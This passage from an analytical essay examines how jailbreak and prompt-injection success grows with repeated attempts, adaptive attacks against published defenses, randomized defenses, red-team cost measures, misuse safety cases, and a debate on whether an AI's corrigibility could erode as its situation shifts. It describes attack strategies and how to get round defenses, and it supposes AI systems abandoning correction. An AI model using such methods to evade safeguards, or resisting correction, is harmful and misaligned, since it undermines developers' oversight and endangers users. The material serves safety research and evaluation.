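If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

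The formula only works if the attempts differ. When the operator turns off the randomness in how a model picks its words, the same prompt should get the same answer every time, so a thousand attempts count as one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends counting the model's distinct responses.

Someone who repeats a request in this way doesn't need to know the model's weak points. Each attempt is random, and the only adversarial step is to keep going until an answer is useful. Random noise and an adversary are two ends of a scale of how much selection someone applies. At one end, a user sends a prompt once and accepts the answer. Someone who tries many random variants and keeps the best result applies a little selection, since the relative entropy of best-of-n selection grows only logarithmically with n. Someone who uses each refusal to improve the next prompt applies more. At the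 far end, an attacker knows the model and its defenses and optimizes a prompt against both.

### From one request to many

For a single request, the probability that all n attempts fail drops exponentially as n grows. Researchers usually test many requests, though, and the share for which every attempt fails tends to drop much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between requests.

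Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that their average is 0.5. The share of requests that survive n attempts is then 1/(n + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. If every request had p = 0.5, the share would be less than 1 in 10³⁰ after 100 attempts. The shares differ because, with the even spread, requests with a high p fail almost at once and the survivors are mostly requests with a very small p.

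More generally, the result depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. If their density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large n

share of requests that survive n attempts ≈ constant × n^(−b)

This is a power law, and the even spread is the case b = 1. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share that survives. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this density near zero.

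They checked the explanation on jailbreak data for several models and 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed. With no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average, its attack success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

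### Random changes to prompts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) collected the jailbreak data in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by sending each request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its letters and capitalization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, 41% within 100 random variants and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 variants, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. These models are now old, but the experiment showed that random variation can often produce a jailbreak with no guidance beyond a check for success.

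Changing the prompt mattered more than the randomness in the model's choice of words. On three models, trying 500 random variants of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the unchanged request 500 times. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variant again, it worked only about 20% of the time. Most of the successful variants had therefore raised p without making a harmful answer the most likely outcome.

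Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats these attacks as escapes over a barrier. In this model, a random variant of a request succeeds with probability

p = exp(−α − η/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks words. The number α depends on the request, and η varies from one random variant to the next. The formula resembles exp(−V/ε) for escape under weak noise, with temperature as the noise strength ε, except that α stays the same at every temperature.

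This exception matters to an operator who hopes to make a model safer by lowering its temperature. Suppose a variant succeeds 1% of the time at T = 1. If the whole barrier scaled with 1/T, halving the temperature would square that probability, giving 0.01%. With α = 2.14, the average Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probability falls only to about 0.085%. When predicting success rates at four temperatures Biroli had not used for fitting, the version with a constant α had between an eighth and a quarter of the error of the version without it.

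The evidence comes from five models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Most of the tests added numerical noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than changing its text. A check that changed letters in the prompt gave a similar pattern. The absolute success rates are unreliable. When people reviewed a sample of answers from one model, they agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's "unsafe" verdicts. Using a stricter judge gave higher barriers, but the formula still predicted well how the success rate would grow with more attempts.

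### Forecasting from small tests

Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p for each request from 100 attempts and putting it into the formula, can underestimate the risk when none of the 100 succeeds. The estimate of p is then zero, which implies that no attempt will ever succeed, even though the true p could be 1 in 300.

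Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a smooth distribution to the values of p, which supplies the missing hard requests. The power law then gives

share surviving N attempts ≈ share surviving n attempts × (n/N)^b

The power law and the obvious method were each used to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts per request from the results of 100. In a test of random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the power law predicted 89% and the obvious method 77%, while the actual rate was 93%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the power law and 12.0 for the obvious method.

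Biroli argues that no fixed power law is right, because b rises with the number of attempts. In one experiment, b rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. When Biroli used 100 variants per request to predict survival over as many as 10,000, the barrier model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by about 1.7 on one and 1.9 on the other. On one of the models, both methods worked about equally well up to roughly 300 attempts, so the disagreement matters most for long forecasts.

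When a finite set of requests is tried a very large number of times, eventually only the hardest request is likely to survive, and the average then follows that request's exponential curve. Biroli thinks this explains why other researchers have reported a switch from a power law to an exponential. If so, the switch results from the size of the test and is not a property of the model.

Biroli also suggests that a wide spread of barriers can help a defender at large budgets, because some requests then stay out of reach. This is true of the average over all requests. But a wide spread also makes the lowest barrier lower, which helps an attacker who needs just one useful answer and doesn't mind which.

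A company releasing a model usually has a different forecasting problem. It will receive a huge number of different queries, most of them only once, and wants to know whether any will produce a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring the probability that each test query produces the behavior, even if this probability is tiny. Let p(n) be the probability for the riskiest query one would expect among n. They found that

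−ln p(n) ≈ constant × n^(−k)

and they fit the constant and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. Developers can therefore predict that a model may give a dangerous answer after release, even if it never gave one in testing.

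Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast misuse among 90,000 queries after testing 900. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also forecast how often instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Nobody was trying to provoke those answers, so these forecasts are closer to an ordinary escape rate.

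The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt, and adaptation would quickly undermine the forecast. In the example, a single use of the riskiest query among 100,000 succeeds 1.7% of the time. A user who notices that it looks promising and sends it 100 times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If that user posts it online, the once-rare query may become common. The original forecast could be accurate for the old mixture of queries and useless for the new one. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with recent queries while the model is in use, which would help if the mixture changes slowly enough.

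### Random variation against guided search

A guided search uses the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next, often using a second language model to rewrite the prompt. Published comparisons often allow guided search and random variation different numbers of queries, which makes it hard to tell whether guided search has the large advantage one would expect. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on five models with equal limits on queries to the model under attack. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded with random variation and with one well-known guided search.

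| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 queries | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 queries | GPT-4o, 100 queries | Average of five models, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 43.5% | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| Guided search | 60.5% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |

On Llama, guided search was ahead of random variation after 5 queries but behind after 100. On GPT-4o, it was still far ahead after 100. On two open-weight OpenAI models, random variation succeeded on 92% and 71% of requests, compared with 58% and 22.5% for guided search. He et al. suggest that another guided method struggled on these two models because their refusals were nearly identical, which would give a search that learns from refusals little information.

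The guided method that needed the fewest queries averaged 3.9 per request, compared with 42.5 for random variation, and succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average. It achieved this partly by calling a helper model many times before each query. No guided method in the comparison was efficient in both queries and helper-model calls.

An attacker can both optimize a prompt and sample many answers. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) found that dividing a fixed computing budget between the two raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

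### Defenses against attackers who adapt

The attacks discussed so far were not designed to beat a particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email.

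Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses tested, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Two defenses that try to keep a model focused on the user's instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones.

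One of the defenses was circuit breaking, which Hughes and colleagues had also attacked. They succeeded on 52% of requests using 10,000 random variants per request, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded on every request in its test. The two tests had different set-ups, but the gap suggests that even many random attempts can greatly understate what an adversary can do.

Another defense runs the model twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless substitute, and compares the model's behavior in the two runs. An automated search succeeded against this defense 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

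Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every test. This is again selection from many attempts, although the attempts were far from random.

The adaptive attackers had large computing budgets, and the researchers did not look for the smallest budget that would work. Their results therefore give only an upper limit on each defense's escape threshold.

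Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, resisted almost all attacks that used prompts built from fixed templates. In tests by AI4I (2026), at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 such attempts on each model succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, and these usually worked within the first one or two rewrites. Testing only with fixed prompts would have missed most of the models' remaining weaknesses.

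Success rates also vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported prompt-injection figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

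If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate over 200 attempts was much lower, probably because some test scenarios are far harder to attack than others, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

More recent results are mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

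### Randomizing the input

An operator can also use random variation as a defense. A program makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters or words in each, and runs the model on all of them. If the model refuses most of the copies, the user gets a refusal.

Randomly changing several copies of a prompt and taking a majority vote on the results can stop an optimized prompt that depends on its exact wording. Suppose an attack works only if 20 particular words are unchanged, and the program changes each word with a probability of 10%. All 20 stay the same in about 12% of copies. With 11 copies and a majority vote, the attack succeeds only about once in 1,200 attempts, even if it always worked on the undefended model. Similarly, some jailbreak prompts stopped working when Peng and colleagues slightly changed a model's weights.

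One way for the attacker to respond is to send the same prompt again, because the program makes new random changes each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* lists a randomized defense and random changes by the attacker as the only two sources of genuinely different attempts. If one attempt in 1,200 succeeds on average, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 800 attempts. A limit on repeated queries would therefore be an important part of the defense.

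The attacker can also optimize against the randomization by scoring each candidate prompt on how often it works across many random changes. This favors prompts whose effect comes from their meaning rather than their exact characters. If the search finds a prompt that works on 70% of the altered copies, the majority vote over 11 copies raises the attacker's success rate to about 92%.

Such a search takes more queries. Estimating a success rate of around 70% to within about five percentage points takes roughly 100 trials, so each candidate may need 100 queries instead of one. Attackers who can run the model and the defense on their own computers need only more computing time. Those with just a chat window have to send the queries to the real system, where the operator may notice them.

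Nasr and colleagues did not test a defense of this kind, but several of the successful attacks they describe were ordinary readable sentences, which would probably still work with a few letters changed. Stronger random changes would disrupt more of these attacks but also make honest requests harder for the model to understand.

In principle, randomized smoothing could give a guarantee for prompts, as it does for pictures, but only against an attacker who changes at most a certain number of characters. An attacker can put the same request in entirely different words, which changes nearly every character, so the guarantee would miss many realistic attacks.

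### Queries, computing and expert time

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Inserting the word "not" adds only three letters but can reverse the meaning of a request, while a translation into French changes almost every word and keeps the meaning. One could compare a model's internal representations of the two prompts, but those differ from model to model. Attackers also usually have no reason to keep a jailbreak close to the original request, whereas someone altering a photograph may want the change to be invisible.

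Researchers therefore measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how much it changes the prompt. Queries are the easiest unit to count. He et al. prefer them because every attack through a chat window requires queries, and because companies limit the number of queries and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Counting queries leaves out any work the attacker does between them.

The computation an attack uses is a partial measure of the effort behind it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. The paper counts the arithmetic operations that three attacks had used, on average per request, by the time they had succeeded on half of a set of 200 requests. The figures below give these counts in trillions for two sizes of the same model.

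| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 |
| Search using the model's gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 |

On the larger model, the gradient search needed nearly 18 times as much computing as the templates and 20 times as much as it did on the smaller model. Most of the increase between models came from size, because a model with 14 times as many weights needs about 14 times as much computing each time the search runs it. The larger model was therefore not necessarily 20 times as resistant. Even on larger models, the gradient search needed little computing in absolute terms. Ten steps on all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model's size, or about one to three minutes per request.

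A change to a model can increase the compute needed for one attack while reducing it for another. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B raised the compute needed for repeated rewriting from 31 to 45 trillion operations. But the gradient search, which had never reached a 50% success rate before this training, now reached it with 189 trillion operations. A defender who measured only rewriting would have missed this weakness. The compute needed also differed by a factor of up to about five between kinds of harmful request on the same model.

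The amount of computing an attacker uses is a poor measure of an attack when the attacker can copy someone else's work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that needs no computing. It argues that such prompts soon stop working, because developers are likely to fix the weaknesses they use. Until then, other people can reuse a prompt that took a lot of computing to find while doing almost none themselves.

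Counts of queries or operations don't measure human ingenuity, which mattered a great deal in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also considers how long its expert testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request. They found one in every system they tested, but the time required rose for certain models and kinds of request. UKTN (2025) reported an increase from minutes to several hours, or roughly 40-fold. These times depend on the testers' skill and the techniques they already know, so another team might need much more or much less time to break the same system.

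## Should worst-case guarantees replace escape rates?

When somebody chooses the disturbance, one can argue that an escape rate is the wrong measure of safety altogether. The argument has four steps:

1. The adversary chooses the disturbance after studying the system.
2. No fixed probability distribution then describes the disturbance, so the escape rate is undefined.
3. If some disturbance within the adversary's budget causes a failure, the adversary will find it.
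4. A safety claim should therefore state the budget that the system withstands.

The first step isn't true of everyone who attacks a system. Many people copy a jailbreak from the internet without studying the model, and a developer can estimate their success rate in the ordinary way. But someone had to study the model to create that jailbreak. Good evidence supports the second step for attackers who do study the model, since the success rates of fixed attacks predicted very little about how some defenses fared against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

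### A distribution over attackers

Even if no distribution describes which attack a determined adversary will choose, a defender can put a distribution on the adversaries and their budgets. Suppose N people attack a system, and a share q of them have a budget above its escape threshold. If all of these succeed, and each attacker's budget is independent of the others', then

expected number of breaches = Nq

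chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If 0.1% of 10,000 attackers can exceed the threshold, the expected number of breaches is 10, and the chance of no breach is about 1 in 22,000. The population as a whole therefore has an escape rate, but calculating it requires the escape threshold.

If each breach does a separate, limited amount of harm, the expected number of breaches is what matters. But a successful attack on an AI system is often easy to copy. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, and someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can upload the altered weights. The chance of at least one breach then matters much more, because everyone else may be able to repeat the first one. The last column below assumes that all 10,000 attackers copy the first success.

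| Share who can exceed the threshold | Expected breaches without copying | Chance of at least one | Expected breaches with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% | 100 |

Suppose a developer strengthens the system so that only a tenth as many attackers can exceed the threshold, as in the change from the first row to the second. This prevents 90% of the breaches if nobody copies, but only 37% if everybody does. The developer has to get well below one expected breach before further improvements have their full effect.

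The near certainty of a breach in the first row also depends on knowing q. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the developer has overlooked a weakness that 1% of attackers could exploit, and that otherwise nobody can get in. The expected number of breaches is still 10, but the chance of at least one is only 10%. Uncertainty about the system affects all the attackers at once, so their successes are not independent.

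The distribution of attackers' budgets matters as much as the threshold. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Suppose attackers are as skilled as the experts, and the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. The number who can get in then falls from about 8,500 in 10,000 to 9. If the share willing to spend more than t minutes is instead 10/t, the number falls from 10,000 to about 240. The experts' times are the same in both cases, but far more attackers still get in under the second distribution because a few are very persistent.

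### Failures that nobody finds in time

The third step assumes that attackers search well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that finding the worst attack on a language model is much harder than finding the worst change to a picture. Text is made of separate words or characters, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient from one prompt to a better one. Some automated methods do little better than random search. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks typically fall well short of a 100% success rate, even against models with no defenses.

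This helps defenders less than it might seem to, because they rely on the same methods to test their own systems. They also have to find every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

The research organization FAR.AI has tried to estimate the cost of finding a successful attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of widely known jailbreak techniques on four models in July 2026. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. Finding a universal combination by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the paper gives only a lower limit on the cost for those models.

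A lower limit of this kind depends on the search that produced it. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, as many as 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of working combinations might remain. The test also left out methods that adjust the attack in response to the model's answers.

The 500 combinations that experts put together were universal far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the experts mostly did best on the same models and subjects as the random search (the rank correlation was 0.93). Random testing therefore located the weak areas quite well but greatly underestimated how easily an expert could exploit them.

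Defenders can also respond after an attack begins. If a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and the developer blocks it within a day, someone who needs access for 30 days has to find about 30 jailbreaks, which takes about 210 hours. The threshold then depends on how quickly the developer detects attacks as well as on the model. An attacker whose jailbreak goes unnoticed still needs only 7 hours. Developers can't patch weights that an attacker has downloaded. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

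### Safety cases that estimate the cost of misuse

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their argument combines a distribution of attackers with a measurement of how much effort the safeguards require of them.

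The company first hires a red team, a group of people who try to get around its safeguards, and gives them a list of harmful requests. For each member, it records how many requests the model has fulfilled after each hour of work. Banning accounts would interrupt these tests, so the company lets the red team continue and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to open new accounts.

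The company then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. Safeguards delay the attacker. If an attacker could make r requests to an unprotected model in time r/Q, and getting around the safeguards for those requests takes extra time E(r), they need time r/Q + E(r) to reach the same chance of success.

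For example, suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and anyone who works for 10 weeks with an unprotected model has a 5% chance of success. If 8% of them would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. If safeguards add six weeks of work and only 2% would persist for the full 16 weeks, the expected number falls to 0.1. The company subtracts the risk that would exist without its model, since some attackers might succeed anyway.

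The red team keeps working after release, possibly through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The company also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they sell for less than a novice might pay. The lowest black-market price is a direct estimate of the escape threshold in money, and it reflects the work of people the company could never have hired.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because each attacker still needed time to use the model's help. A company that can repair or withdraw its model within one month would therefore act in time. But they assumed the jailbreak wouldn't change the number of attempts, and a widely shared one might well attract more people. A month would also be too slow for harms that take only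 a few days or a few requests.

The model covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and its key inputs come from expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its structure still answers the second step of the argument well. It gives an expected amount of harm per year, much like an escape rate, but the company gets this figure by measuring how much effort an adaptive attacker needs.

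### A budget without a norm

A developer can use the fourth step to decide what form a safety claim should take, but not to prove the claim. To calculate an H-infinity bound, an engineer needs a model of the plant and a way to measure the size of the disturbance and the output. Nobody has a usable plant model for a language model's behavior in conversation, or a way to make either measurement.

Rando and colleagues explain why limits on the size of a disturbance worked better for pictures than for language models. A classifier should give the same answer after a tiny change to a picture, so withstanding all such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A language model should refuse to give harmful help whatever the user types, and this requirement implies no natural limit on the size of the change.

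Measuring the output is also difficult. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model can make mistakes or be compromised by an attack itself. Counting successes also requires judgment. A user who pastes in a dangerous recipe and asks the model to repeat it has obtained harmful text but learned nothing. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building principled defenses while the goals and limits of attacks remain so vague.

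A claim such as "this model withstood seven hours of expert work" is therefore a test result, not a guarantee. It may also apply to only some uses of the model. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often update their models without announcing it, so the figure may not describe the version people are using.

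Stating an attack budget is still more informative than reporting a 99% refusal rate on test prompts, provided the claim also specifies what the attackers knew, what methods they used and what kinds of harm they tried to cause. Other researchers can then try to break the system with a smaller budget.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust control is a compromise between assuming one noise distribution and allowing any disturbance. The engineer specifies a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and designs for the worst one. *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems* (2025) notes that this approach suits cases where engineers estimate the distribution from samples. Risk-sensitive control also protects against altered distributions, but it subtracts a penalty for each alteration instead of fixing a set in advance. According to *Distributionally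 Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023), an advantage of an ambiguity set is that engineers can tell exactly which distributions the controller guards against.

One common set contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein-2 distance of the expected one. This distance measures how far one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other:

W₂(P, Q) = √( minimum of E|w − w′|² )

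The minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes w from P with outcomes w′ from Q. For example, adding a kick of length 1 to 1% of runs changes the distribution by at most √0.01, or 0.1. This bound holds even if the noise model gives such a kick zero probability, which would make the relative entropy infinite.

Even a small Wasserstein distance can allow a large increase in the probability of crossing a safety boundary. Suppose a single burst of noise has about a 3 in 10 million chance of crossing a flat boundary 5σ away. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget of 0.24σ can raise that chance to 1% by pushing the 1% of outcomes closest to the boundary across it and leaving the rest unchanged. Shifting every outcome 0.24σ toward the boundary would raise the chance only to about one in a million.

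Kargin, Hajar and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control*, use a set of this kind to limit regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows all future disturbances. In the worst distribution, the disturbance is the expected noise with some components amplified. A component that causes regret ρ per unit of energy grows by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ/γ)

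where γ depends on the size of the set. In a small set, γ is large and the noise barely changes. As the set grows, γ falls toward the largest value of ρ, and nearly all the extra energy goes into the most damaging component. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) describes a related method as a generalization of H-infinity control to distributions.

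Whether this helps against an adversary depends on the choice of ambiguity set. In *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026) studied linear systems whose full state the controller can observe. They assumed that the disturbances are independent, average zero, and come from the same unknown distribution. They proved that an ordinary H2 controller is then optimal for every ambiguity set of this kind, and only the guaranteed performance changes. For instance, if the noise might have 21% more variance than expected, the engineer keeps the same controller and guarantees a cost at most 21% higher.

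This result is useful for random noise, but it assumes independence and so excludes the adversary's main advantage, which is timing each push to build on the last. Kargin and colleagues allow disturbances to be correlated over time, so their set can include such pushes. An engineer who calls a controller "distributionally robust" should therefore say whether the set allows an adversary to choose the timing.

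### Protection against most disturbances

Another compromise is to require that a system withstand most disturbances of a given size and accept failure on the rest. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call this probabilistic robustness. For a tolerance ρ, an image classifier is robust on a picture if

probability that a random change leaves the answer correct ≥ 1 − ρ

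This is basin stability with a required minimum, applied to one picture at a time.

Robey and colleagues trained such a classifier by generating random changes to each picture and reducing the average error on the worst fraction ρ of those changes. They compared this with standard training and with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from changes selected by an attack. All the changes were too small to see easily. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, including one common form of adversarial training.

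| Training | Correct on unchanged pictures | Withstood at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

Probabilistic training made the classifier much more resistant to random changes but slightly easier to attack. On this test, allowing just 1% of random changes to cause errors left the classifier with almost no protection against an adversary.

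Robey and colleagues also proved that in a simple high-dimensional problem, probabilistic robustness barely reduces accuracy, whereas withstanding every change reduces it by an amount that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. They present this as an advantage of the method. The geometry of random directions suggests a less favorable reading, that accuracy barely falls because the requirement is so weak. In a million dimensions, withstanding 99% of random pushes of length up to 1 requires a flat boundary to be only about 0.0023 away, while withstanding an adversary requires it to be at least 1 away.

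*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image classifiers. In most cases, adversarial training also improved resistance to random changes, but training against random changes did not improve resistance to attacks. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unchanged pictures, which may partly explain why it looks worse on random changes in the table. Of the pictures each classifier got right when unchanged, about 98% withstood random changes after adversarial training and 94% after probabilistic training.

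For a camera that must cope with dust and poor light, the more accurate classifier may be the better choice. But if someone might deliberately alter the pictures, even a very small ρ measured with random changes provides little assurance.

### Shifts that nobody chose

Some disturbances push a system steadily in one direction even though nobody intends harm. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this to a model's refusals, and changes in how people use an AI system can do it too. The people overseeing an AI may also make systematic errors. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* gives the example of overseers who put too much weight on a current ideology and have no interest in arguments against it. An AI that faithfully follows their corrections would perpetuate the error. One reply to that essay suggested that the basin may be very thin in some directions and thick in others. If so, the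 direction of such an error could matter more than its size.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025, argues that ordinary testing can't protect an AI from shifts of this kind. It compares AI developers to engineers who are building a new type of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They quickly find and fix leaks, excess drag and poor handling. But the customer needs a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the ship passes every lake test, more lake tests won't reveal any further faults, and the engineers have to work out from theory how rust, salt and large waves will affect it.

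In the comparison, the storm is the situation of an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it behaves as it does. It might discover goals it had no way to pursue before, or drop habits that had kept its behavior acceptable. Developers would see neither problem in early tests. If they notice a bad behavior, they can train the AI not to show it, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause. The essay concludes that corrigibility will almost certainly not survive this change if developers rely only on testing and fixing.

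Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that ship engineers can test for wear by scratching the paint off bolted joints, leaving them in warm seawater to rust quickly, and measuring their strength. The reader suggested that AI developers might find similar shortcuts as the field matures. The essayist replied that applying the results of safe tests to unsafe conditions takes a theoretical understanding that nobody has yet. The ship engineers' shortcut also relies on theory, because they know how warm water speeds up rust.

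Another reader asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as the problem developed and warn its developers. The essayist agreed this could happen but expected most such changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. Others answered that people often take years to break a habit or lose a religious faith. A third objection was that a more capable AI could do more of the correcting itself, so progress wouldn't stop where human testers run out of ideas. This depends on the AI still wanting to be corrected, which is the point in dispute.

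The essay's near certainty of failure is hard to justify. It rests on imagining faults that would pass every test and judging how plausible each one is, a method that by the essay's own account could overestimate the risk. There is much better support for the narrower claim that passing tests gives little information about conditions very different from those tested.

The essay also calls jailbreaks an imperfect analogy for this problem, because they involve an active adversary and developers can keep finding and patching them. Attackers thus expose faults that developers can fix, while a gradual shift may go unnoticed until the system fails.

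Neither an escape rate nor an escape threshold describes such a shift well by itself. In the double well, a steady push of 0.1 toward the hilltop is far below the amplitude threshold, so without noise it never gets the particle out. But the push also lowers the barrier, which reduces V from 0.5 to about 0.32. With noise at ε = 0.025, the push cuts the mean crossing time from 2.2 billion time units to about 1.5 million. A steady push of 0.3, still below the threshold, cuts it to very roughly 60.

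An engineer can deal with this by setting a limit on the shift and calculating the escape rate for the worst shift within it. If steady pushes never exceed 0.1, the engineer can promise a mean escape time of about 1.5 million time units. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) applies a similar idea to controllers. Its ambiguity sets limit the average disturbance and the random variation around it separately, and its experiments include disturbances with an unknown, nonzero average.

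Shipbuilders can base the limit on records of ocean waves and measurements of rust. AI developers have no agreed unit for how far an AI's situation has shifted from its test conditions, so they can't yet say how large a shift their system should withstand.
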